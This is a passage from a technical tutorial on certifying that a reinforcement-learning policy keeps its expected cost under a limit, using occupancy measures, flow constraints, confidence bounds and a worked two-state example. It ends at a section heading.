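# Certifying the Safety of a Learned Policy with Occupancy Measures and Confidence Bounds

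## Policies, costs and occupancy measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the program observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, and training adjusts its choices to increase the total reward. Training produces a policy (written π), which gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy can collect a high reward and still do harm, as when a delivery robot saves time by cutting through a loading bay, so whoever deploys it may want evidence that the harm stays within bounds. A certificate is a statistical form of such evidence. It states that a specified policy keeps its expected cost within a specified limit, and the procedure that issues it has only a small, stated probability of passing a policy that exceeds the limit.

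Certifying that a policy is safe requires knowing how often it ends up in costly situations. This frequency depends on both the policy π and how the environment responds. The usual tool for describing it is the occupancy measure, the share of time that the policy spends in each state taking each action. The environment's dynamics and the limit on cost are both linear in these shares, which makes them much easier to check.

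### A decision problem with a cost limit

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward and a transition kernel P, where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It is called "Markov" because the next state is assumed to depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) also has one or more costs whose expected totals must stay under limits. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) also includes a discount factor and a distribution over starting states in its definition, and both matter. Everything here assumes finitely many states and actions.

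The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future costs count. A cost that falls t steps after the start has weight γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and they sum to 1/(1−γ) = 10. Multiplying the discounted total by 1−γ turns it into a weighted average cost per step. If each cost lies between 0 and 1, so does the average. The cost limit b is on this normalised scale. Conventions differ between papers. Tercan and Ozay leave the total unscaled, while Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the factor 1−γ to the reward and call the result the policy's score. Confusing the two conventions makes a limit wrong by a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

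A stationary stochastic policy assigns fixed action probabilities to each state, regardless of the time step or what happened before. A deterministic policy is the special case in which one action in each state has probability 1.

An example with two states, normal (N) and hazardous (H), illustrates these ideas. Each episode starts in N, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each step in H costs 1, and each step in N costs 0. In N, the policy chooses between "slow", which leads to H with probability 0.01, and "fast", which leads to H with probability 0.1; otherwise the system stays in N. From H, it always returns to N at the next step. The cost limit is b = 0.05, or 0.5 on the unscaled total. A stationary policy is determined by its probability of choosing "fast" in N. The three policies used as test cases choose "fast" with probability 0, 0.5 and 1.

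### The occupancy measure and its flow constraints

For a policy π, the normalised occupancy of state s and action a is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t\ge 0} \Pr\big[(s_t,a_t)=(s,a)\big]\,(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t.$$

The sum adds up the probabilities of being in that state and taking that action at each step from step 0 onwards, each multiplied by its discount weight. The factor 1−γ makes the entries for all state-action pairs sum to 1.

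The formula can also be read in a second way that is useful for sampling. Suppose that the episode ends with probability 1−γ before each action. The probability that it ends at step t is then (1−γ)γ^t, which is the weight in the sum, so μ(s,a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and about to take action a when the episode ends. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) derives the measure in this form, as a distribution over state-action pairs after averaging over a geometrically distributed time. At γ = 0.9, just over half of the weight falls on the first seven steps, and a hazard that appears only after a hundred steps receives almost no weight.

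Not every list of shares that sums to 1 can come from a policy. The system cannot spend half its time in H if H is hard to reach and releases it after one step. The flow constraints express this restriction, one equation for each state s:

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} \mu(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a').$$

The left side is the total occupancy of state s over all actions. The first term on the right is the part that comes from episodes starting in s, where ρ(s) is the probability of starting there and 1−γ is the weight of step 0. The last term is the inflow from all state-action pairs. Each pair's occupancy is multiplied by the probability that the pair leads to s, then discounted once because arrival comes one step later. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls measures that satisfy such equations "valid". We use the word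 the same way and also require the entries to be nonnegative.

Milosevic and Scherf write out the derivation line by line. They first separate step 0 from the rest of the sum. For every later step, they replace the probability of being in s with the probability of each possible predecessor times its chance of leading to s, summed over predecessors, and shift the time index back by one. The sum then contains the occupancy measure itself. Adding the equations over all states shows that the total T of all entries satisfies T = (1−γ) + γT, so T = 1. A separate constraint that the entries sum to 1 is therefore unnecessary, as Cevher (2025) notes in his lecture slides.

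In the two-state problem, let p be the chance of moving from N to H under the policy. Nothing starts in H, so its equation reads μ(H) = 0.9p·μ(N). Since the two state totals sum to 1,

$$\mu(H) = \frac{0.9p}{1+0.9p}.$$

| Policy | p | N, slow | N, fast | H | Against the limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.01 | 0.9911 | 0 | 0.0089 | 0.0411 under |
| Even mix | 0.055 | 0.4764 | 0.4764 | 0.0472 | 0.0028 under |
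| Always fast | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9174 | 0.0826 | 0.0326 over |

The even mix is easy to verify by hand. For state N the right-hand side is 0.1 for the start, plus 0.9 times the inflow. The inflow is 0.99 × 0.4764 from slow moves that stay in N, 0.9 × 0.4764 from fast moves that stay, and 0.0472 from H, together 0.9476. That gives 0.1 + 0.8528 = 0.9528, which matches the two N entries in the table. For H the right-hand side is 0.9 × (0.01 × 0.4764 + 0.1 × 0.4764) = 0.0472, again a match. (Rounded or estimated entries will always miss the equations by a little, and how large a miss to accept is a question of its own.)

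### Expected cost as a linear function

The fourth decimal of μ(H) matters here because μ(H) is the policy's cost. In general, the normalised expected cost is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\mu_\pi(s,a).$$

The equation holds because we can write the expectation at each step as a sum over state-action pairs and then sum over time first. The right-hand side is an inner product, the sum of each pair's cost times its occupancy. It no longer involves time explicitly, and it depends on the policy only through μ.

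A policy is therefore safe when its occupancy measure satisfies one linear inequality, ⟨c, μ⟩ ≤ b. This inequality, the flow constraints and the condition that no entry is negative together define a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Csaba Szepesvári describes the same region in his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), with the limits scaled by 1−γ. Since the region is convex, any weighted average of two safe valid measures is also safe and valid. Finding the best safe policy means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. This is a linear program, for which efficient solvers exist.

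The two-state problem has three state-action pairs and two flow equations, so its valid measures form a line segment, with "always slow" at one end and "always fast" at the other. The cost limit cuts the segment at μ(H) = 0.05, which corresponds to choosing "fast" about 54% of the time. If the operator earns a reward for every fast move, the solution to the linear program is that cut point. The best safe policy is then randomised, and its margin, the distance between its true cost and the limit, is zero. Optimising under a constraint often leaves no margin, which is awkward for anyone who has to certify the result from data. Requiring deterministic policies would avoid the cut point, but Szepesvári shows in his own two-state example that the resulting loss can be as large as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst.

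### From a vector back to a policy

So far the argument runs from policies to vectors. Certification also needs the other direction, since an optimiser may hand over a vector and the tester has to know which policy, if any, it describes. The correspondence theorem settles this. Every policy's occupancy measure is nonnegative and satisfies the flow constraints. Conversely, every nonnegative vector that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy

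$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')}.$$

Dividing each entry by the total for its state recovers the action probabilities. For the even mix, this gives 0.4764/0.9528 = 1/2 for each action.

To prove the converse, we start with a valid vector and form the policy by dividing each entry by its state's total. Let d be the row vector of these totals and P^π the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under that policy. The flow constraints become d = (1−γ)ρ + γdP^π. Because γ is below 1, the only solution is d = (1−γ)ρ(I − γP^π)⁻¹. The policy's true state occupancies satisfy the same system, so they equal d, and multiplying them by the action probabilities gives the original vector.

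*Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) presents the result, Theorem 6.9.1 in Puterman's textbook, as a one-to-one mapping between policies and occupancy measures. This is correct when every state has positive occupancy. If the policy never reaches some state, the division that recovers its action probabilities there is 0/0, and as Tercan and Ozay note, any probabilities may be filled in. Many policies then share one measure. The version in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does not need the positive-occupancy condition in the direction that matters for certification, which is that a policy built from a valid measure has that same measure as its occupancy. The ambiguity does not affect the expected cost, since unreached states contribute nothing, but it means that an occupancy measure carries no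 information about how the policy would behave in those states.

An occupancy measure depends on the policy, the transition kernel and the starting distribution. If episodes began in H instead of N, even the always-slow policy would have a cost of 0.108, more than twice the limit.

### Policies with memory

Real systems often act on more than the current state. For example, a controller may combine several policies or keep learning while it runs. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche et al., 2022) proves that the occupancy measure of any policy with memory is also the occupancy measure of some memoryless policy. This follows from the derivation of the flow constraints, which assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, but assumes nothing about how the policy chose the action. The occupancy measure of a policy with memory therefore satisfies the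 same constraints, and dividing it by its state totals gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure.

The result was already known for finite problems. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, acknowledge that textbooks had reported the countable case for decades, and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits the proof to a 1988 paper by Borkar.

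Two policies with the same occupancy measure can still behave differently. Consider a controller that tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode and then goes always slow or always fast until the end. It is not memoryless, because it has to remember the coin toss. Its occupancy of H is the average of the two pure policies' occupancies, (0.0089 + 0.0826)/2 = 0.0457, which is under the limit. The memoryless policy with the same measure chooses "fast" with probability 0.48 at every visit to N. Both have the same expected cost, so both count as safe. But half of the coin-tossing controller's episodes have an expected cost of 0.0826, well above the limit, while the other half have an expected cost of 0.0089. Someone who cares about the spread between episodes needs a different kind of limit, such as a chance constraint, which caps the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a budget.

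### Where the linear view comes from

The linear-programming approach is much older than the current interest in safe reinforcement learning. Piunovskiy and Zhang, in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (2024) and its preprint, *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023), cite a paper by D'Epenoux as perhaps the first to recast a discounted decision process as a linear program. They trace the modern approach, which studies the corners of the convex set of occupancy measures, to Borkar. In a discounted problem, each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, like the two ends of the segment above. With J cost limits, under mild conditions, some optimal policy is a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies.

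The abstract of *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994) already outlines most of the approach to discounted problems with costs: the set of achievable occupancy measures, the optimality of stationary policies and the linear program that finds them. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) became the standard reference. According to Routledge's table of contents, its part on discounted cost opens with the occupation measure (an older name for the occupancy measure) and its linear program. Recent work applies the same framework to other settings. For example, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study episodes of fixed length, where each step has its own occupancy measure and no discount is necessary. A policy is still safe when its measure satisfies a set of linear cost limits.

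### What "with high probability" refers to

If the transition kernel is known, the tester can solve the flow equations and compare the resulting cost with the limit, without using statistics. In practice the kernel is usually unknown and the tester has only data, so the certificate involves a probability, which is the part readers most often misread.

The policy, the kernel and the starting state fix the even mix's true cost at 0.0472, but the data vary from one test to the next. Suppose a tester runs the always-fast policy ten times, ends each run by the lottery described earlier, and passes the policy if no run ends in H. Each run ends in H with probability 0.0826, so the probability that none does is 0.9174^10, or about 0.42. This procedure would therefore pass an unsafe policy about 42% of the time. A procedure with failure probability δ = 0.05 has to keep that figure at or below 5% for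 every policy that breaks the limit.

When a certificate holds "with probability at least 95%", the 95% describes the procedure over repeated draws of the data. It is not the probability that this particular policy is safe or the share of episodes that will be free of hazard. The policy either meets the limit or does not, and assigning a probability to that would require a prior belief about policies of its kind. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm executes during learning has zero constraint violation. When the limit applies to the total cost of an episode, "zero violation" means that each policy's expected total stays within the limit, so a single episode can still exceed it. "High probability" allows for the chance that the algorithm went wrong because its data were unrepresentative.

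## Choosing the claim, the tolerance and the verdicts

A tester who picks the limit after seeing the data can almost always find one that the policy meets. The failure probability δ then loses its meaning, because it applies only to a procedure whose rules do not depend on the results. So the tester has to decide before seeing the data what quantity to bound, how much excess to tolerate, and what to conclude if there are too few data to show whether the policy meets the limit.

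### Two policies with the same expected cost

The occupancy measure makes expected discounted cost easy to work with, but policies with the same expected cost can behave very differently. Suppose the two-state problem has a third action in N, a "shortcut" that the policy takes once, at the start. With probability 0.0524 the shortcut wrecks the system, which then costs 1 at every later step. Otherwise the system reaches a depot and stays there at no cost. The steps after the first have a total weight of 0.9, so this policy's expected cost is 0.9 × 0.0524 = 0.0472, the same as that of the even mix, which chooses "fast" half the time.

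| | Even mix | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost (limit 0.05) | 0.0472 | 0.0472 |
| Largest possible episode total, unscaled | 4.74 | 9 |
| Probability that the total exceeds 5 | 0 | 0.0524 |
| Probability of 20 moves without hazard or wreck | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The even mix can enter H at most every second step, so its discounted cost never exceeds 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 4.74. Its costs are small and frequent, and only about a third of its episodes avoid H for the first 20 moves. The shortcut policy has a discounted cost of 0 in about 95% of episodes and 9 in the rest. A certificate for the limit of 0.05 would not distinguish the two policies, since each has a margin of 0.0028, but they rank in opposite orders in the last two rows of the table.

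Weighting harms by severity can fix part of this. If a wreck is a hundred times worse than a moment in H, the cost function should assign it a hundred times the cost, and the wreck will then dominate the expected cost. But someone has to choose the ratio, and the limit still applies to an average. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can meet an expected-cost limit while violating safety in every trajectory. They consider such a limit unsuitable for autonomous driving, where a single collision is unacceptable. Expected cost is better suited to harms that add up over many episodes, such as wear, wasted energy or minor delays.

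### Limits on single episodes

Written out for a budget d, a chance constraint is

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) > d\Big) \le \eta.$$

Here η is the largest acceptable share of overspending episodes. A certificate for a chance constraint contains two probabilities, η for the policy's episodes and δ for the test.

A step-wise limit requires the system to stay in a safe set at every step up to some horizon, again with probability at least 1−η. Some formulations drop η. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one in which the total cost stays within the budget with probability 1, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes one in which every step must satisfy a threshold, even during training. Sampling alone cannot establish such a claim, because any number of clean episodes is compatible with a small enough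 chance of a bad one. Proving it also requires knowledge of the system's structure. The bound of 4.74 above, for example, relies on knowing that H always releases the system after one step.

A linear inequality in the occupancy measure over the original states cannot, in general, express a chance constraint. The coin-tossing controller from the previous section shares its occupancy measure with a memoryless policy, so any function of the measure, linear or not, has the same value for both. But the controller completes 20 moves at zero cost in (0.99²⁰ + 0.9²⁰)/2, or 47%, of its episodes, and the memoryless policy does so in only 33%. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, add that the set of policies satisfying a chance constraint is generally not convex, so the linear program from the previous section no longer applies.

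The original state doesn't record how much cost the episode has already accumulated. With a budget of 5, a system in N is unlikely to exceed it if its costs so far total 1, but much more likely to if they total 4.9. Adding the remaining budget to the state distinguishes the two cases. The probability of exceeding the budget from a given state and remaining budget is then an average of the same probability one step later, with the step's cost deducted from the budget. Lu and Yi build their certificates on this recursion, and *Saute RL* (2022) also adds the remaining budget to the state during training, so that a policy can become more careful as its budget runs down. The constraint is linear again over the enlarged states, because exceeding the budget is now an event with its own occupancy. The drawback is a larger state space, since every original state has to appear once for each level of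 remaining budget.

An expected-cost limit also bounds the probability that a single episode has a high total cost. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability that an episode's total exceeds d is at most the expected total divided by d. A policy that meets b = 0.05 has an expected total of at most 0.5, so its total exceeds 5 in at most 10% of episodes. To lower that bound to 1%, the tester would have to certify a limit of 0.005, which even the always-slow policy does not meet.

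Chen and colleagues give the corresponding result for step-wise safety. If the average share of unsafe steps in an episode of T+1 steps is at most η/(T+1), then at most a share η of episodes ever becomes unsafe. This follows from adding up the probabilities of being unsafe at each step. The converse is false, as the shortcut policy shows. Over 20 moves it goes wrong in about 5% of episodes, but it also spends about 5% of its time wrecked, which is 20 times the level the rule permits. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that a suitable expected-cost limit can imply the probabilistic one but is not equivalent to it. Limiting expected cost is therefore sound, but it is so conservative over long horizons that a tester who cares about single episodes should usually test them directly.

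### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Whatever the quantity, the tester also has to decide whether a small excess counts as a failure. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, define two versions of the learning problem. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy that an algorithm returns may miss the constraint by a small amount ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not miss it at all. Both versions also require a reward within ε of the best that any safe policy achieves. Vaswani and colleagues write the constraint as a floor on a second reward. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, write it as a ceiling on cost, which is the form here:

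$$\text{relaxed: } \langle c,\mu_\pi\rangle \le b+\varepsilon, \qquad \text{strict: } \langle c,\mu_\pi\rangle \le b.$$

In the two-state problem, a policy that chooses "fast" 61% of the time has a cost of 0.055. With b = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, it meets the relaxed condition but fails the strict one.

The reward condition matters for learning, but someone certifying a finished policy can ignore it. A relaxed claim at 0.05 with ε = 0.01 is then equivalent to a strict claim at 0.06, and the certificate is clearer if it gives 0.06 as the limit. The value of ε also depends on how the totals are scaled. Vaswani and colleagues leave theirs unscaled, so an ε of 0.01 in their theorems is 0.001 on the normalised scale at γ = 0.9.

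Tightening the limit turns a relaxed guarantee into a strict one. An operator who needs the cost to stay within 0.05 can give b′ = 0.04 to a procedure that overshoots its limit by at most 0.01. Liu and colleagues subtract a gap Δ from the limit b for strict feasibility and add a small amount to b for relaxed feasibility. The sign depends on whether the constraint is a ceiling or a floor. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens by setting b′ = b + Δ because its constraint is a floor, but the same change would loosen a cost limit.

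Tightening the limit reduces reward. At a limit of 0.04, the best policy chooses "fast" about 40% of the time instead of 54%, and the discounted share of time spent on fast moves falls by about a quarter. The Slater constant ζ is the gap between the original limit and the cost of the safest policy, here 0.05 − 0.0089 = 0.0411. If Δ is larger than ζ, no policy meets the tightened limit, even though safe policies exist. Strict feasibility also takes more samples when ζ is small.

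### Treating "unsafe" as the null hypothesis

A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only if the data would be unlikely under it. The certificates here use the null "the cost exceeds b", so the policy passes only when the test rejects that null. δ therefore limits the probability of the worst error, which is certifying an unsafe policy. If the null were "the policy is safe", the policy would pass by default when there were no data.

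In the earlier example, ten runs each end at a random time, and none ends in H. A policy whose cost was exactly at the limit would produce this result with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Because this probability is well above δ = 0.05, the runs cannot justify a pass, but they do not suggest a violation either.

The tester needs three verdicts because the data may not settle whether the cost exceeds the limit b. Suppose the tester computes a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the cost, each wrong with probability at most δ. The verdict is "certified" if U ≤ b, "violated" if L > b, and "unresolved" otherwise. With b = 0.05, the verdict is "certified" for bounds of 0.01 and 0.04, "violated" for 0.06 and 0.11, and "unresolved" for 0.03 and 0.07. Before any data arrive, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the verdict is "unresolved".

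The middle verdict has precedents in statistical model checking, which tests properties of random systems by simulating them. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview, describes tests with two error probabilities and an "indifference region" around the threshold, where either answer is acceptable. The null hypothesis in these tests is that the property holds. For a safety limit, the region should lie entirely on the safe side, say from 0.04 to 0.05. The tester then aims for high power on policies below 0.04, keeps the probability of passing a policy above 0.05 to at most δ, and accepts that policies in between, such as the even mix at 0.0472, may stay unresolved. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) describes an approximate test that may neither accept nor reject near the boundary.

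Lu and Yi's learning algorithm has a similar outcome. It searches for policies whose estimated chance of overspending, plus an allowance for sampling error, stays within a tightened limit, and it returns "unresolved" if it finds none. This result does not prove that every policy is unsafe, since more data might shrink the allowance enough for one to pass.

For deployment, "unresolved" should have the same effect as "violated", because neither permits release. The two still call for different work. A violated policy needs changing, and an unresolved one needs more data or a larger margin. (Testing again and again until the policy passes would break the guarantee unless the procedure allows for it.)

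### What other certificates claim

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they examine single decisions or whole trajectories, and how strong a guarantee they give. The most mature tools are formal and examine single decisions. Given the neural network that implements a policy, a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, they check whether any input in the region produces an unsafe output. In the survey's example, an obstacle is directly ahead of a robot, and the tool checks that bounded sensor noise cannot make the policy choose "forward".

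Such a proof covers every input in the region, including those the policy rarely or never reaches, so it complements an occupancy measure, which leaves out unreached states. But the tool analyzes the network without its environment. Even if it proved that a policy never chooses "fast" in N, the policy would still occasionally enter H, because slow moves sometimes lead there. The even mix would also fail this check because it sometimes chooses "fast", although it meets the cost limit.

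Formal verification is the better choice when a policy must never make a specific decision, and the survey recommends solvers that return a counterexample for debugging. The main obstacle is scale, because exact verification is NP-hard and mapping the whole unsafe region is harder still. On the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic method covered 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

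Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, bound the share of bad episodes directly. They run the policy N times in a simulator and count the k episodes whose discounted cost exceeds a threshold. With confidence 1−β, the true probability of exceeding it is then at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\left[k+\ln\tfrac{1}{\beta}+\sqrt{\ln^2\tfrac{1}{\beta}+2k\ln\tfrac{1}{\beta}}\right],$$

or 1 if the formula gives more. (This ε is a probability and has nothing to do with the tolerance above, while β plays the role of δ.) With their settings of N = 10,000 and β = 0.00001, the even mix would never exceed a total of 5 and would get a bound of 0.0023. The shortcut policy would exceed it about 524 times and get a bound of about 0.065. Their method therefore separates two policies that an expected-cost limit cannot tell apart.

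In Singh and Easwaran's experiments, policies with longer training reached safety probabilities of 0.997 in a navigation task, 0.824 in mountain car and 0.984 in cartpole, compared with 0.333, 0.303 and 0.141 for policies with less training. They also fit a "barrier region", meant to contain the policy's trajectories, but the probability bound does not need it. That bound is the standard Chernoff bound on a count, which requires only independent episodes and a complete count of the bad ones. When they entered k = 100 for a policy with thousands of violations, the policy appeared highly safe, and they warn that such figures are incorrect.

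This approach is preferable when the concern is a single bad episode and a faithful simulator can produce thousands of episodes. It needs neither a finite state space nor a transition model. However, each bound applies to one policy, and episodes from another policy cannot be used to compute it without some correction.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) target step-wise safety in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They train a model to predict the system's states and measure its errors on 1,000 calibration trajectories. They then use conformal prediction, a method for turning past errors into prediction intervals, to construct a region around each predicted state that should contain the true one. For each of 2,000 new starting states, they check whether these regions avoid the unsafe set at every step. They take the fraction of starting states that pass, reduce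 it by a correction for sampling, and multiply the result by factors for the remaining error. This gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe up to the horizon.

With their settings, the bound cannot exceed about 0.83, even if all 2,000 starting states pass. (The sampling correction is 0.03, and the factors are 0.9 and 0.95.) Their theorem also assumes that coverage is guaranteed for every fixed starting state, whereas standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over starting states. Within these limits, the results are useful. In cartpole, their policies kept a high certified probability for at least 50 steps, and none of the competing methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In the drone tasks, two competing methods also had good safety bounds, but only because the drone learned to stay almost still. The method suits continuous systems with a short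 horizon where leaving the safe set once is a failure. For costs that accumulate, an expected-cost claim is more natural.

Control theorists use "certificate" differently. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety certificate as a function of the state whose properties prove that some control can keep the system within its constraints. For a low-dimensional system with known equations, such a function can guarantee safety for all time, which no set of sampled episodes can do. However, the definition is for deterministic dynamics and does not include a failure probability.

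### A template for the certificate

These claims are easy to confuse, so a certificate should include enough detail to show which one it makes. The entries below are for a test of the even mix.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Even mix, frozen before the test: "fast" with probability 0.5 in N |
| Cost definition | 1 for each step in H, 0 for each step in N |
| Limit | Expected cost at most 0.05, normalised (0.5 unscaled), no excess allowed |
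| Horizon | No fixed end; recording stops after 100 steps, and the unrecorded weight is below 0.00003 |
| Discount | γ = 0.9 |
| Failure probability | δ = 0.05 for a false "certified", and separately 0.05 for a false "violated" |
| Data source | New, independent episodes of this policy, their number fixed in advance |
| Assumptions | Every episode starts in N; transition probabilities stay the same; the log records every visit to H |

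The tester fills in all of these fields before collecting data and adds the verdict afterwards. The assumptions need as much care as the numbers, because a certificate based on episodes that began in N does not show that the cost is higher when episodes start in H.

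## Testing whether a vector is a valid occupancy measure

A tester who runs a policy and logs its episodes is sampling from the policy's true occupancy measure, which always satisfies the flow constraints. The estimated cost may be inaccurate because the sample is small, but the measure being estimated exists. If the tester is instead given a vector of shares and told that it describes some policy, the vector may not satisfy those constraints. A cost below the limit is then not evidence of safety until the tester has checked the vector against the dynamics.

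Optimisers are one source of such vectors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework Under a Linear Programming Formulation* (2025) writes constrained reinforcement learning as a linear program over the occupancy measure and solves it with a stochastic primal-dual algorithm. Algorithms of this type penalise constraint violations instead of ruling them out, so the vector they stop at usually violates the flow constraints to some extent. A neural network that outputs occupancies may violate them more, because nothing in its structure ties the outputs to the dynamics. Density-ratio methods, which use data from another policy, can have the same problem. An estimate that stops counting after a fixed number of steps also violates the constraints, because it omits all later steps.

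The check below assumes that the tester knows the transition kernel. An estimated kernel adds its own error, which a later section covers. When the kernel is known and the problem is small, the tester can solve the flow equations and ignore the vector. The check is useful when there are too many states to solve the equations, because it needs only one pass through them.

### The flow residual

Let ν be the candidate vector, with no negative entries. For each state s, we subtract the left side of the flow equation from the right:

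$$r(s) = (1-\gamma)\rho(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}\nu(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a') - \sum_a \nu(s,a).$$

The flow residual is R(ν) = Σ|r(s)|, which is zero exactly when ν is valid. A positive r(s) means that more probability flows into s than ν records there. If s is a costly state, this error is dangerous because ν can understate the policy's cost.

Even an invalid vector defines a policy π, since the tester can still divide each entry by its state's total. This policy has a true occupancy measure μ, and the residual limits how far ν can be from it:

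$$\sum_{s,a}|\nu(s,a)-\mu(s,a)| \le \frac{R(\nu)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, prove this as a lemma on the way to an algorithm that learns from an expert's demonstrations. The proof is short. Let d be the row vector of ν's state totals and P^π the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under π. Since ν(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s), the residual is

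$$r = (1-\gamma)\rho + \gamma dP^\pi - d.$$

The true state totals d_π satisfy the same equation with zero on the left:

$$0 = (1-\gamma)\rho + \gamma d_\pi P^\pi - d_\pi.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the starting distribution:

$$r = (d_\pi - d)(I-\gamma P^\pi).$$

Because γ is below 1, we can invert the matrix and write the inverse as a series:

$$d_\pi - d = r + \gamma\, rP^\pi + \gamma^2\, r(P^\pi)^2 + \dots$$

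Multiplying by P^π moves the amount in each state to its successors, in proportions that sum to 1. Positive and negative amounts may cancel, so the total absolute value can shrink but not grow. The total absolute value of the γ^t term is therefore at most γ^t R(ν), and that of the whole series is at most R(ν)/(1−γ). Since ν and μ divide their state totals among actions in the same way, the error summed over state-action pairs equals the error summed over states.

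If a vector violates one flow equation, the dynamics carry the error forward, and only discounting is guaranteed to shrink it over time.

The lemma in Kamoutsi and colleagues' paper appears to have no factor of 1/(1−γ), because their flow operator already divides by 1−γ. Combining the lemma's inequality with the residual defined above would understate the error by a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9.

### From the residual to a cost bound

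Suppose that every cost lies between 0 and 1 and that ν sums to 1. The true measure also sums to 1, so whatever ν understates in some entries it overstates by the same total in others. Each of these totals is half the absolute error. Only the understated entries can push the true cost above the reported one, and at worst they all have cost 1. Hence

$$\langle c,\mu\rangle \le \langle c,\nu\rangle + \frac{R(\nu)}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

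The same argument gives a lower bound if the allowance is subtracted instead of added. If ν does not sum to 1, the factor of one half is no longer justified, and the allowance is R(ν)/(1−γ).

This also determines how large a residual to accept, so the tester needs no separate tolerance. The tester passes the policy if the right-hand side is at most b, so the residual may be at most 2(1−γ) times the gap between the limit and the reported cost. The entries for the even mix in the earlier table, rounded to four decimals, are 0.4764, 0.4764 and 0.0472. Their residual is 0.00007, so rounding can lower the reported cost by at most 0.0004, and the true cost is at most 0.0476. The rounded vector therefore passes, even though this policy's margin is thin.

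### A false pass

The always-fast policy has a true cost of 0.0826, above the limit of 0.05. Suppose an optimiser returns the policy's occupancy as 0.96 in N and 0.04 in H. These entries are nonnegative and sum to 1, and they give a cost of 0.04. A tester who checked only these things would wrongly certify the policy as safe.

The vector violates both flow equations. It has 0.96 in N, and the probability of moving from N to H is 0.1, so the occupancy of H should be 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.0864, but the vector has 0.04. For N, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.96 + 0.04) = 0.9136, but the vector has 0.96. The two sides of each equation differ by 0.0464, so the residual is 0.0928 and the cost bound is 0.04 + 0.464 = 0.504, and the tester refuses the certificate.

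Because the lower bound is below zero, the verdict is "unresolved". The tester can tighten the bound by keeping the policy fixed, replacing the candidate's state totals with the right-hand sides of the flow equations, and recomputing the residual.

| Vector for always fast | Occupancy of H | Residual | Possible range of true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.0400 | 0.0928 | 0 to 0.504 |
| After one round | 0.0864 | 0.0084 | 0.0446 to 0.1282 |
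| After two rounds | 0.0822 | 0.0008 | 0.0785 to 0.0860 |

After two rounds the lower bound exceeds 0.05, and the verdict becomes "violated". In the worst case, however, each round only multiplies the residual by γ, so reducing it to a tenth takes 230 rounds at γ = 0.99.

### How loose the bound is

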